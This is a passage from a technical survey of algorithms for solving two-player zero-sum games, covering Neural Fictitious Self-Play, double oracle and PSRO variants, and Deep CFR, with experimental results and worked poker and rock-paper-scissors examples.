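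For comparison, Heinrich and Silver trained a deep Q-network (DQN), the method that had learned to play Atari video games, in plain self-play. They tried 12 combinations of settings and kept the best. DQN's policy was highly exploitable, as a deterministic policy in poker must be. A second network that passively recorded DQN's average behaviour did not approach equilibrium either. They attribute the difference to the data each method trains on. DQN players generate all their games from one rapidly changing policy, while NFSP players mostly follow an average that changes more and more slowly. The experiment shows that one value-based method fails in self-play, but it does not test policy-gradient methods, which can learn mixed policies directly.

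In limit hold'em, the networks received only the cards and the betting history, with no hand-made grouping of similar hands. Heinrich and Silver tried nine configurations and played the best against the top three programs of the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition:

| Opponent | NFSP's result (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|
| escabeche | −52.1 ± 8.5 |
| SmooCT | −17.4 ± 9.0 |
| Hyperborean | −13.6 ± 9.2 |

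NFSP lost to all three. If the margins are standard errors, the two smaller losses are less than two standard errors from zero. Heinrich and Silver called NFSP competitive with superhuman programs because the top half of the competition's entrants won up to 50 mbb per hand from one another. But NFSP played these matches with a deterministic policy that always took the average network's most likely action. During training, this policy lost about 20 mbb per hand to SmooCT, while the average policy lost about 50. The convergence theory covers only the average policy, and nobody measured how exploitable the deterministic one was.

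These results are now mainly of historical interest. A tabular program had already essentially solved limit hold'em in 2015. The new finding in 2016 was that a neural network could come close to the strongest programs without expert knowledge of poker.

### Where the method breaks down

The Q-network never finishes learning a best response because the policy it is responding to keeps changing. Heinrich and colleagues showed that if a policy earns at most ε less than a best response, and the opponent's average policy then moves by a step of size α, the shortfall grows to at most ε + α(R − ε). Here R is the gap between the game's largest and smallest payoffs. At iteration 1,000, with α = 1/1,000, the learner may therefore have to make up as much as a thousandth of the payoff range to keep its shortfall from growing. The task gets easier as α shrinks, but they left open whether a fixed amount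 of training per iteration always suffices.

Q-learning adds another weakness, because all the actions that a player mixes at an equilibrium have the same value, so small estimation errors determine which one the greedy policy picks. *Monte Carlo Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested NFSP on simple games. In matching pennies, which has two actions per player, tabular fictitious play converged within 200 iterations, while NFSP took more than 3,000. In rock-paper-scissors, NFSP took more than 10,000. On a 4x4 Othello board, NFSP's exploitability oscillated and did not converge.

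The average network also lags behind, because only one game in ten adds to its data and the reservoir gives old records the same weight as new ones. After 10 million games, best responses from the first million, when the Q-network had barely begun to learn, still make up about a tenth of the buffer. In a tabular experiment, Heinrich and Silver tested a rough equivalent of favouring recent records by replacing the shrinking step of 1/t with a constant one. With larger constant steps, exploitability fell faster at first but levelled off at a higher value.

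NFSP also has trouble with large action sets. Q-learning has to compare every action to find the best, so NFSP cannot handle continuous actions directly (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, *XDO*, 2021). To test it, *XDO* had to divide a continuous range into bins. The average network has one output per action, which is inefficient when only a few are legal in any position. For games about guarding a network, *Solving Large-Scale Extensive-Form Network Security Games via Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (2021) replaced those outputs with a neural network that scores each legal action given the current state.

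Fictitious play converges slowly. Rudolph and colleagues note that it requires solving a complete reinforcement-learning problem at every iteration and may need many iterations. NFSP avoids solving each problem in full by training both networks continuously, so its best responses are never fully trained.

### Repairs

Most of the repairs to NFSP replace Q-learning. Zhang and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, the lookahead method behind AlphaZero, to find the best response. Their version converged on 4x4 Othello, where NFSP did not. But Othello has no hidden information, so the test doesn't show how the method performs on the games NFSP was designed for. They also trained a tactical planner for a ten-against-ten shooting game they had built, and it won 75 of 100 games against college students.

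A separate version by Zhang and colleagues kept Q-learning but ran four games in parallel, which makes the data more varied and reduces the memory needed. On a simplified Leduc, it reached an exploitability of 0.64 in two hours, against 0.75 for ordinary NFSP. Both results are poor compared with the 0.06 that Heinrich and Silver reported on standard Leduc, so the gain may be due more to a weak baseline than to parallel play.

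Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Optimize Neural Fictitious Self-Play in Regret Minimization Thinking*, replaced the best response with regret matching, which chooses actions in proportion to how much the player regrets not having taken them. They argue that this makes the shortfall from a best response shrink steadily. In their plots, the method is less exploitable than NFSP on Leduc, Liar's Dice and Tic-Tac-Toe. In Leduc matches of 40 million hands in each seat, their program won an average of 0.07 per hand.

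Policy-gradient learners are the most natural replacement, since they learn from fresh games and do not need to rank every action. Kawamura and Tsuruoka (2019), in *Neural Fictitious Self-Play on ELF Mini-RTS*, used one as the best-response learner in a small real-time strategy game. *Improving Fictitious Play Reinforcement Learning with Expanding Models* (2019) identifies this learner as PPO and adds that Kawamura and Tsuruoka ran many games at once to keep the data current. They found that NFSP scaled much better when they first trained the networks by simple policy-gradient self-play. Self-play alone also produced a strong policy, although no theory guaranteed it, a result that anticipated the argument Rudolph and colleagues made six years later.

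Reddi and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in 2026. They combined NFSP with PPO and with PQN, a recent form of Q-learning for parallel games, and trained each for 10 million steps with ten random seeds. On Kuhn and Leduc poker, both combinations had lower exploitability than plain PPO and plain PQN, which tended to oscillate. On Leduc, the combinations were still clearly short of equilibrium, and in two-player hold'em they usually failed to break even against ReBeL.

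Other researchers dropped the average-policy network. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), recent methods often store past policies and draw one at random as the opponent, so a player needs no memory of its own behaviour during training. *Mastering Strategy Card Game (Legends of Code and Magic)* (2023) describes a program, built on a related idea, that won two championships in the COG 2022 game-playing competitions. In *Mastering Strategy Card Game (Hearthstone) with Improved Techniques* (2023), the current policy trains against a mixture of its earlier versions. For continuous actions, *DiffFP* (2025) uses a diffusion model, the kind of network used in image generators, as the best-response policy.

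## Policy-space response oracles

NFSP compresses all its past best responses into one average network, weighting them equally. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) keep each trained policy as a separate network and calculate how often to use each one. The calculation comes from double oracle, an algorithm for games written as a payoff table.

### Double oracle

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) studies a robot that has to cross a building while an opponent hides sensors along the way. The game's payoff table has a row for every path and a column for every sensor placement, and there are far too many paths to list. But if the robot knew how often the opponent used each placement, it could find the best path by solving an ordinary shortest-path problem, which computers do quickly. Double oracle uses fast best-response programs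 like this, called oracles, to solve the whole game from a small part of the table.

Each player starts with one action, and the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Solve the small game in which both players may use only the actions found so far.
2. For each player, find the best response to the opponent's solution among all the actions in the full game.
3. Add these responses to the players' sets, or stop if neither earns more than the current solution.

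In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players start with only Rock. The tables show the row player's payoff.

| | Rock |
|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 |

The only solution is Rock against Rock. The best response to Rock is Paper, so both players add it.

| | Rock | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 |

Paper does better than Rock against either action, so both players choose Paper every time. The best response to Paper is Scissors.

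| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The solution now plays each action with probability one third. Every action earns 0 against it, so the algorithm stops at the equilibrium. Exploitability was 1 after each of the first two solutions and 0 after the third. The naive learner from earlier finds the same three actions but then goes back to Rock, and fictitious play only approaches the equilibrium.

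Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium, because the game has finitely many actions and every iteration before the last adds at least one new action. Player 1's payoff from a best response to player 2's current mixture is an upper limit on the value of the game, and player 1's payoff when player 2 best-responds to player 1's current mixture is a lower limit. The gap between the two limits is the NashConv of the current solution, which measures how far it is from equilibrium.

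If every action has to enter the table, as in rock-paper-scissors, double oracle is slower than solving the full game directly. The hope is that in larger games most actions never need to enter it. In the robot problem, for example, no sensible path contains a loop. McMahan and colleagues needed 14 to 47 iterations on seven versions of this problem. On a map of 135 by 113 cells with 92 sensor placements, double oracle took 18 seconds and a standard linear-programming solver took 8,713, though the solver was running short of memory. On the smallest version, the times were 1.9 and 57 seconds.

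### From double oracle to PSRO

In a large poker game, a row of the table is a complete policy, and no program can compute an exact best response. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exact oracle with deep reinforcement learning and the exact payoffs with averages over simulated games. PSRO works as follows:

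1. Give each player a population of one policy, which picks its actions uniformly at random.
2. Play every policy of player 1 against every policy of player 2 many times, and record the average payoffs. This table is the meta-game.
3. Run a meta-solver on the table to get a probability for each policy in each population.
4. For each player, train a new network by reinforcement learning. At the start of every training game, the opponent draws one policy from its mixture and follows it to the end.
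5. Add the new networks to the populations, play the missing match-ups and return to step 3.

The opponent's mixture stays fixed during step 4, whereas NFSP's Q-network trains against a changing opponent. PSRO also needs no reservoir of past decisions. It outputs the last mixture.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes PSRO as a game-theoretic form of population-based training, in which a program trains against many different policies instead of a copy of itself. The number of match-ups in the table grows with the square of the population size, a computational burden that *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to remove.

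### The choice of meta-solver

The meta-solver decides which opponents the next oracle trains against, and different choices turn PSRO into different algorithms.

| Probabilities for the opponent's k policies | Resulting algorithm |
|---|---|
| All on the latest policy | Repeated best response, which cycles in rock-paper-scissors |
| 1/k each | Fictitious play |
| An equilibrium of the meta-game | Double oracle |

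With a uniform meta-solver, PSRO reduces to fictitious play. The population contains every best response so far, and after k iterations both methods give each one a weight of 1/k. Fictitious play can raise a policy's weight only by adding more copies of it, while an equilibrium meta-solver directly computes equilibrium weights for the current population.

The equilibrium meta-solver often gives many policies a probability of zero, so the oracle never trains against them and learns nothing about the situations that only they lead to. Lanctot and colleagues therefore set a minimum probability for every policy. Their preferred meta-solver, projected replicator dynamics, raises the probability of policies that earn more than the mixture's average, lowers the others, and then raises any that have fallen below the minimum back up to it. In their Leduc poker tests, the best setting gave each policy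 in a population of ten a probability of at least 4%.

### The original experiments

Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO with NFSP on a version of Leduc hold'em they describe as harder than the usual one. They trained up to 20 oracles per player, using 25,000 games for the first and up to 250,000 for later ones. They also tested a parallel version of PSRO called deep cognitive hierarchies (DCH).

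PSRO and DCH improved faster than NFSP at first but then levelled off, and NFSP reached a lower exploitability. NFSP's reservoir held 100,000 records, a twentieth of the number Heinrich and Silver used. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that NFSP learns more accurate probabilities for situations late in a hand, while PSRO can only mix complete policies.

PSRO and DCH earned more than NFSP against three fixed opponents: a random player, a policy from 500 iterations of CFR, and a version of that policy that always takes its most likely action. This is unsurprising because an oracle trains to exploit the policies it faces. The result shows an advantage against weak opponents, but not that the policies are hard to beat.

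The experiments outside poker tested how much players overfit to their training partners. In a laser-tag game on three maps, players trained in pairs with ordinary reinforcement learning lost 34% to 72% of their reward when matched with a partner from a separate training run. DCH reduced the loss to between 6% and 15%.

### Mixing once per game

PSRO draws one policy before the game and cannot switch to another partway through. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, use a guessing game to show why this is a problem. Player 1 writes a string of k bits, one at a time, while player 2 tries to guess each bit and wins only if every guess is right. At equilibrium, player 1 tosses a fair coin for each bit, so a 20-bit string takes only 20 tosses. But a deterministic policy is a single fixed string, so a mixture of deterministic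 policies matches the equilibrium only if it contains all 2²⁰ strings, about a million.

An oracle's objective does not reward randomising, because some deterministic policy is always a best response to a fixed mixture. An oracle could still, in principle, learn a policy that randomises.

The guessing game still allows a good approximation with few policies. If player 1 mixes 100 strings equally, player 2 has at most a 1% chance of guessing right. Zhang and Sandholm therefore built a game in which double oracle finds no good approximation until the end, even though the equilibrium is a single deterministic policy. Both players name a whole number from 0 to n − 1 at the same time. The player with the bigger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if that number is exactly one more than the other. At equilibrium, both players name n − 1.

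Suppose both players start with 0. The best response is 1, which wins 2 points, while any larger number wins only 1 point. When both players hold 0 and 1, the solution of the small game is to name 1, and the best response to that is 2. Double oracle adds one number at a time, and exploitability stays at 2, the maximum, until both players reach n − 1.

If players enter their numbers as k binary digits, n = 2ᵏ, while the number of game states needed to describe the rules grows only in proportion to k. With 20 digits, double oracle takes about a million iterations when it starts at 0. Zhang and Sandholm prove that the expected number of iterations is still proportional to 2ᵏ when the starting policies are random. The tie-breaking rule makes no difference, because the solution and best responses are unique at every iteration.

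Whether the bound is exponential depends on how one measures the size of the game. In the 20-digit version, a player who remembers the digits entered so far has about a million information states, so double oracle needs roughly one iteration per information state. That is far too many when each iteration is a full reinforcement-learning run, but it is not exponential in the number of information states, which is the measure poker researchers normally use.

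When game size is measured by the full tree, Zhang and Sandholm's zero-sum result depends on ties between best responses being broken badly. Their example picks one of k small games at random, and only the first, a game of matching pennies, requires mixing. Against an opponent who always plays 1, player 2 can win only the matching-pennies game. Player 2's actions in the other games make no difference, so 2ᵏ⁻¹ responses are equally good. If the algorithm always picks the least useful of these, it needs at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ iterations. The example fails if the algorithm adds a response only when it strictly improves the payoff. Zhang and Sandholm left open whether some game tree requires exponentially many iterations even without unlucky tie-breaking.

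In practice, double oracle reportedly usually finds strong policies within tens or hundreds of iterations, even in games far too large to enumerate. A likely reason is that large parts of a game tree follow from weak actions, so a good population can ignore them. The proofs rule out a general guarantee of speed but don't show how PSRO will perform on poker or Stratego.

Researchers have since proposed many changes to PSRO. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey by Bighashdel and colleagues, reviews work on scaling, exploration and solving the meta-game, and also cites work on team games and air combat between drones.

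### Training several policies at once

PSRO trains its oracles one after another, and each new network may have to relearn basic skills. DCH trains a fixed number of levels at the same time, each against a mixture of the levels below it. But researchers have to guess the number of levels in advance, and the lower levels keep changing, which makes training less stable for the levels above.

*Pipeline PSRO* (McAleer, Fox and colleagues, 2020) solved the second problem by training several networks at once and freezing them from the bottom up. The lowest network still in training faces only frozen policies, as in PSRO. The networks above it train against mixtures that include the unfinished networks below them. When the lowest network stops improving, the algorithm freezes it, and the next one up, already partly trained, takes its place. With exact best responses, this method has the same convergence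 guarantee as double oracle.

Pipeline PSRO was tested on random matrix games with 15 to 120 actions and on Leduc. On Leduc, with three networks training in parallel, it reached an exploitability of 0.4 almost twice as fast as a simpler parallel version in which every network trains against the same mixture. DCH never reached a low exploitability. An exploitability of 0.4 is still far from equilibrium, and NFSP had reached 0.06 on standard Leduc in 2016.

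The largest test was Barrage Stratego, a shorter form of Stratego with eight pieces per side instead of 40 and a game tree of roughly 10⁵⁰ positions. After 820,000 training games, Pipeline PSRO beat all four existing programs:

| Opponent | Pipeline PSRO's win rate |
|---|---|
| Asmodeus | 81% |
| Celsius | 70% |
| Vixen | 69% |
| Celsius1.1 | 65% |
| Average | 71% |

This was the best result on the game at the time, but the opponents were existing programs that, according to McAleer and colleagues, could not beat even intermediate human players. As a rough check on exploitability, they measured how much each new oracle won against the current mixture, and these winnings fell during training. The winnings are only a lower bound on exploitability, so the fall may partly mean that a fixed amount of training was finding fewer of the remaining weaknesses.

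### Mixing inside the game

A year later, McAleer and colleagues addressed the problem of drawing one policy per game. Their extensive-form double oracle (XDO) lets a player switch between the policies in the population at every information state. Two policies are then enough in the guessing game (one that always writes 0 and one that always writes 1), because switching between them can produce any string.

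XDO reaches an approximate equilibrium in a number of iterations that grows at most linearly with the number of information states. On Leduc, tabular XDO needed about a tenth as many iterations as PSRO. On a modified Leduc and on Oshi-Zumo, a game in which players bid coins to push a wrestler off a board, it reached lower exploitability than CFR with the same amount of computation. McAleer and colleagues also built a neural version, NXDO, which finds best responses by deep reinforcement learning. They describe it as the first deep reinforcement-learning method to find an approximate equilibrium in sequential games with high-dimensional continuous actions.

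XDO saves iterations, but each iteration can take much more work because the small game it solves is itself a sequential game. *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (2023) analyses this work. Each time XDO meets its error target, it halves the target, and halving the error takes about four times as much work. After ten halvings, a single iteration takes about a million times as much work as at the start. In the worst case, the total work is exponential in the number of information states. The paper proposes periodic double oracle, which instead computes a new best response after a fixed number of steps. In a sequential version of Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields, XDO was still much more exploitable than periodic double oracle after visiting more than a million information states.

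### Exploitability that rises during training

Double oracle eventually reaches an equilibrium, but its solutions can get worse before then. Suppose that in the bigger-number game, beating a number x by exactly one paid x + 2 points instead of 2. With the numbers 0 to 8, successive solutions would have exploitabilities of 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 9, then zero at the last iteration. The first solution would therefore be the least exploitable of those before the last. A player with the full population could still name 0 every time and never lose more than 2, but the meta-solver does not choose this because it accounts only for responses within the population.

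*Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) shows the same behaviour in its own nine-action game, where double oracle's exploitability rises at every iteration except the last. Anytime PSRO restricts only one player at a time to the population and allows the opponent any policy in the full game. It looks for the population mixture with the smallest worst-case loss. A larger population can always reproduce the old mixture, so this loss cannot rise between iterations, apart from training error.

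The method uses two learners to find the mixture. A network trains towards a best response to the current mixture, while a regret-minimising rule shifts the mixture towards the policies that do best against that network. When training ends, the response joins the population. The method was tested on matrix games, Leduc, the card-bidding game Goofspiel and a game with continuous actions.

At each iteration, *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) extends this method by also adding a policy that randomises its actions. One such policy can replace many deterministic ones. In the guessing game, a policy that tosses a coin for each bit would be enough on its own.

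### Diversity in the population

Other work tries to keep new policies from resembling old ones. Rectified PSRO trains each policy only against opponents it already beats or ties, so that it becomes a specialist. McAleer and colleagues proved in the Pipeline PSRO paper that this method can stop before reaching equilibrium. Their counterexample adds a fourth action to rock-paper-scissors that has a payoff of 2/5 against each of the other three, so always playing it is the equilibrium.

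Starting from Rock, Rectified PSRO finds Paper and then Scissors. Rock then trains against an equal mixture of Rock and Scissors. The best response to this mixture is Rock, which earns 1/2, while the fourth action earns 2/5. Paper and Scissors are likewise the best responses to the mixtures they train against, so the population stops growing, and its mixture loses 2/5 per game to the fourth action. Ordinary double oracle finds the fourth action immediately because it responds to the mixture of all three, which only the fourth action beats.

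Later methods give the oracle a bonus for behaving differently from the population. PSD-PSRO bases its bonus on how far the new policy's action probabilities differ from those of existing policies. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this bonus on 13-card Goofspiel with four meta-solvers. After 19 million steps of play, the bonus had made the population worse with all four. After 154 million steps, it had helped with three of them and slightly hurt with the equilibrium meta-solver. The bonus thus seems to hurt early in training and help only later, if at all.

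### Choosing policies by their effect on the whole population

Zhang and colleagues argue that the problem is the meta-solver's limited information, because its payoff table contains nothing about policies outside the population. They prove that for any meta-solver that uses only this table, there is a game in which PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or has to add every action first. This result applies to the equilibrium, uniform and replicator meta-solvers. In some of these games, PSRO would finish in a few iterations if the meta-solver had access to all the payoffs.

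Drabent, Kubíček and Lisý (2025), in *Understanding Optimal Portfolios of Strategies for Solving Two-player Zero-sum Games*, prove that finding the best small set of opponent policies of a given size to train against is NP-hard even with full knowledge of the game, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. The opponent's equilibrium policies can be a poor choice because they may give a player no reason to guard against other policies. Adding a policy to a good set can also make the result worse.

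Global PSRO, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, estimates the effect of several possible additions and keeps the best. It measures a population by its population exploitability, which is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of its policies can achieve. Each round has two stages:

1. Pick several mixtures of the current population, one from an ordinary meta-solver and the rest at random. Train a single network to respond to all of them, with the mixture as an extra input.
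2. For each response, estimate what the population exploitability would be if the response joined. Add the response with the lowest estimate, together with the best response trained during that estimate.

They tested it on Kuhn poker, Liar's Dice, Leduc and Goofspiel with 5 and 13 cards, giving every method the same number of game steps. On Kuhn poker, PSRO with an equilibrium meta-solver was slightly better, but Global PSRO did best on the other games. For 13-card Goofspiel, they report these estimates of population exploitability, averaged over four runs:

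| Method | After 19 million steps | After 77 million | After 154 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| PSRO, equilibrium meta-solver | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| PSRO, uniform meta-solver | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
| PSRO, projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.498 | 0.366 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| NeuPL (best version at the end) | 0.244 | 0.169 | 0.132 |

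NeuPL stores the whole population in one network, so its policies share what they learn. NeuPL was ahead early on, which suggests that sharing saves training time, but Global PSRO's final figure was about a third of NeuPL's. Most of Global PSRO's advantage disappeared when Zhang and colleagues randomly chose which policies to add.

The results are given as population exploitability, which is the exploitability of the best possible mixture of the population's policies. A player would still have to find that mixture. For 13-card Goofspiel, the scores come from trained best responses, which can miss weaknesses. All the competing methods were versions of PSRO, so the tests don't show how PSRO compares with NFSP, Deep CFR or policy gradients.

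### Sharing data between the players

Standard PSRO trains each player's oracle on separate games and discards the other player's data. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) instead record one set of games between the current mixtures and train both oracles on it (*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*). In a two-player game, this can at most halve the number of training games.

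The drawback is that the recorded games contain few examples of actions that the current mixtures avoid, and a best response may need those actions. On Kuhn poker, which is small enough for the recorded games to cover, the shared data worked almost as well as separate training. On Leduc, the method stalled at a higher exploitability.

The most successful fix let each player follow its unfinished best response part of the time while recording, much as NFSP's players do. With this change, the method came close to standard PSRO's accuracy on Leduc using half the training games. Replacing every tenth iteration with separate training removed the remaining difference in accuracy.

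Bighashdel and colleagues also prove that the extra exploration raises the error by at most 2Rδ, where R is the gap between the largest and smallest payoffs and δ is the share of exploratory play. Their best setting was δ = 0.5, where the bound equals R. The bound is uninformative there because no player can gain more than R by changing policy.

The poker experiments used a table to compute best responses, so they do not test the method with neural networks. Bighashdel and colleagues used networks in three simulated control games with moving particles, where the improved method matched PSRO on an approximate measure of exploitability.

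### Oracles that write programs

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reinforcement-learning oracle with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model receives the rules of the game and the source code of the opponents in the current mixture, or a summary of that code, and writes a policy to beat them as a program. Unlike neural-network policies, these programs are readable.

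They tested the method, CSRO, on rock-paper-scissors matches of 1,000 rounds against 43 hand-written programs, most of which have patterns that an opponent can exploit. The figures are net points per match:

| Method | Average result | Result against its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| CSRO, revising programs that lose | +159.8 | −37.7 |
| CSRO, with an evolutionary search over programs | +50.5 | −25.2 |
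| PSRO with a neural oracle | −108.9 | −423.2 |

PSRO with a neural oracle did far worse than random play, which breaks even on average. Too little training may be as much to blame as the method. But the equilibrium policy here is trivial to describe, and PSRO still did not come close to it.

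## Deep CFR

NFSP and PSRO both depend on best responses, and finding each one is a separate reinforcement-learning problem. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007), does not compute best responses. It keeps a running total of regret for every action at every information state and shifts the policy towards the actions with the highest totals. Deep CFR replaces the table of totals with a neural network.

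### Regret at a single information state

In each iteration, CFR goes through the game with the players' current policies and computes the instantaneous regret of every action a at every information state s:

r(s, a) = c(s) × [u(s, a) − u(s)]

Here u(s, a) is the player's expected payoff for taking action a at s and following the current policy afterwards, and u(s) is the expected payoff for following the current policy from s onwards. The difference in brackets is the advantage of the action. The weight c(s) is the probability that chance and the opponent's choices lead to s if the player always tries to reach it. Researchers call c(s) × u(s, a) the counterfactual value of the action because it assumes the player tried to reach s, which may not be true.

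The weight leaves out the player's own choices because otherwise an information state that the player currently avoids would have a weight of zero, and CFR could never detect that going there had become worthwhile. It does include the opponent's choices and chance, since a mistake in a situation that rarely arises lowers the player's expected payoff only slightly.

CFR sums the instantaneous regrets over all iterations to get the cumulative regret R(s, a). It then chooses the next policy by regret matching, which plays each action in proportion to its cumulative regret, counting negative regrets as zero. If three actions have cumulative regrets of 3, 1 and −2, the next policy plays them with probabilities 3/4, 1/4 and 0. If no action has positive cumulative regret, the policy plays all actions with equal probability.

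In the bluffing game from earlier, for example, both players start by choosing each action half the time. Each cell gives the figure for the first action, then for the second.

| Information state | Regrets, iteration 1 | Regrets, iteration 2 | Cumulative regrets | Policy in iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 with a winning card: bet, check | 0.125, −0.125 | 0, −0.5 | 0.125, −0.625 | 1, 0 |
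| Player 1 with a losing card: bet, check | 0.125, −0.125 | 0, 0.5 | 0.125, 0.375 | 1/4, 3/4 |
| Player 2 after a bet: call, fold | 0.25, −0.25 | 0, −1 | 0.25, −1.25 | 1, 0 |

In iteration 1, a bluff with the losing card earns −$2 when player 2 calls and $1 when player 2 folds, for an average of −$0.50, while checking earns −$1. The current policy therefore earns −$0.75, and the advantage of betting is $0.25. Chance deals the losing card half the time, so the regret for betting is $0.125.

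After the first iteration, only betting and calling have positive total regret, so in iteration 2 player 1 bets every card and player 2 calls every bet. Each bluff then loses $2, while checking would have lost $1. That gives checking a regret of 0.5, and in iteration 3 player 1 bluffs only one time in four. The naive learner from the first section would have stopped bluffing. CFR's policies also keep changing, but their averages approach the equilibrium of one bluff in three and two calls in three.

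### Why the average policy approaches equilibrium

Suppose neither player could have earned more than ε extra per iteration by using one fixed policy throughout. A fixed policy earns the same on average against the opponent's successive policies as it does against the opponent's average policy. So a best response to player 2's average policy earns at most ε more than player 1 actually earned, and likewise with the players swapped. Because the players' actual earnings sum to zero in a zero-sum game, the two best responses together earn at most 2ε. The exploitability of the average policies, which is the average of what the two best responses earn, is therefore at most ε.

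This reduces the search for an equilibrium to keeping regret low, but the regret in question covers complete policies for the whole game. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive counterfactual regrets at the separate information states. CFR can therefore treat each information state as a small problem of its own. Regret matching keeps the average regret at each one below Δ√A/√T after T iterations, where Δ is the gap between the largest and smallest payoffs and A is the largest number of actions at any information state. For a player with N information states, the overall average regret is at most

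Δ × N × √A / √T

CFR's bound shrinks at a rate of 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many iterations. Unlike the guaranteed rate for fictitious play, this rate does not get worse as the number of actions grows, although the constant in front of it grows.

In practice, CFR converges much faster than its bound guarantees, as Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2019) note in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, the paper that introduced Deep CFR. In Kuhn poker, a player can win or lose at most 2 chips and has six information states with two actions each, so the bound is 34/√T. It guarantees an exploitability of 0.01 only after about 11.5 million iterations.

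### Tables and abstraction

The regret table needs an entry for each action at each information state, and limit hold'em has about 3 × 10¹⁴ information states. Zinkevich and colleagues therefore solved a simplified game, or abstraction, in which the program treats similar hands as identical. They sorted hands into ten groups in each betting round by a measure of their chance of winning that favored hands whose prospects were still uncertain. This left 57 million information states. After two billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the resulting policy had an exploitability of 2.2 mbb/g.

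That figure counts only opponents who are limited to the same groups. An opponent who can tell the hands apart may win much more, and nobody could measure how much at the time. Designing the groups also takes expert knowledge of the game. Brown and colleagues add that the process is circular, because knowing which hands can safely share a group requires knowing the equilibrium.

### Sampling the game tree

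Plain CFR visits every position in every iteration. Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues showed in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* (2009) that CFR can visit a random part of the tree instead, provided the sampled regrets are right on average. This family of methods is called Monte Carlo CFR.

Deep CFR uses external sampling, a version of Monte Carlo CFR. In each pass through the game, one player is the "traverser". The program tries every action for the traverser and samples one action whenever the opponent or chance moves. A pass therefore reaches information state s with probability c(s), which is the weight in the regret formula, so the program only has to record the advantages it finds. Outcome sampling, the other main version, plays out one complete game per pass and never has to return to an earlier state to try another action.

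Sampling makes each iteration faster but noisier. For external sampling, Lanctot and colleagues proved a regret bound that holds with probability 1 − p and is larger than the bound for plain CFR by a factor of 1 + √2/√p. For a probability of 95%, that factor is 7.3, so the same guarantee takes about 54 times as many iterations. However, each pass through a game with 100 million positions visits only about 10,000 of them if the players make roughly equal numbers of decisions.

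In experiments on a seven-card version of Goofspiel with 98 million positions, an iteration took 110 seconds with plain CFR and 0.15 seconds with external sampling. External sampling and outcome sampling both reached an exploitability of 0.25 after visiting a few million positions, while plain CFR needed 2.5 billion. External sampling beat plain CFR by a wide margin in three of the four games tested. In the fourth, a form of Tic-Tac-Toe with delayed disclosure of moves, its lead was smaller and outcome sampling did worse than plain CFR.

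### Giving early iterations less weight

CFR starts with nearly random play, and its early mistakes can affect its regret totals for a long time. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, illustrate this with a choice between three actions with payoffs of 0, 1 and −1,000,000. The first iteration plays each action with probability one third, for an expected payoff of about −333,333. The first two actions therefore both get a regret of about 333,333, although the second is better. The gap between their totals grows by only 1 per iteration, so CFR takes 471,407 iterations to settle on the second action.

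Linear CFR multiplies the contributions of iteration t to both the regrets and the average policy by t. The gap then grows by 2, 3, 4 and so on, and Linear CFR reaches the same point in only 970 iterations. Its theoretical bound is worse than that of plain CFR by a factor of 2/√3. Deep CFR uses this weighting.

### How Deep CFR works

Deep CFR uses two kinds of network. Each player has an advantage network, which takes an information state and outputs a number for each action. An average-policy network is trained once, at the end. The advantage networks learn from a reservoir buffer called the advantage memory, and the average-policy network learns from a separate one called the policy memory.

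In each iteration t, the program does the following for each player in turn:

1. It makes a fixed number of passes through the game with that player as the traverser, using external sampling. Both players choose their actions by regret matching on the outputs of their advantage networks.
2. At each of the traverser's information states, it tries every action and passes the resulting payoffs back up the tree. It subtracts the payoff of the current policy from the payoff of each action, and stores these sampled advantages in the traverser's advantage memory together with the number t.
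3. At each of the opponent's information states, it stores the opponent's current action probabilities in the policy memory, again with the number t.
4. When the passes are complete, it discards the traverser's old advantage network and trains a new one from random initial weights on the whole advantage memory.

The new network V minimises

t′ × [ sampled advantage of a − V(s, a) ]²

summed over the actions and averaged over the memory, where t′ is the iteration that produced the record. The factor t′ gives the linear weighting. After the last iteration, the program trains the average-policy network in the same way on the policy memory, with action probabilities in place of advantages.

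A network trained on squared error learns the average of its training targets, while CFR uses their sum. The policy is the same either way, because regret matching depends only on the ratio of the regrets. In the bluffing game, player 2's cumulative regrets after two iterations were 0.25 for calling and −1.25 for folding. The weight c(s) of that information state was 1/2 in the first iteration and 1 in the second, so without linear weighting the average of the stored advantages would be those regrets divided by 1.5, which is 0.17 for calling and −0.83 for folding.

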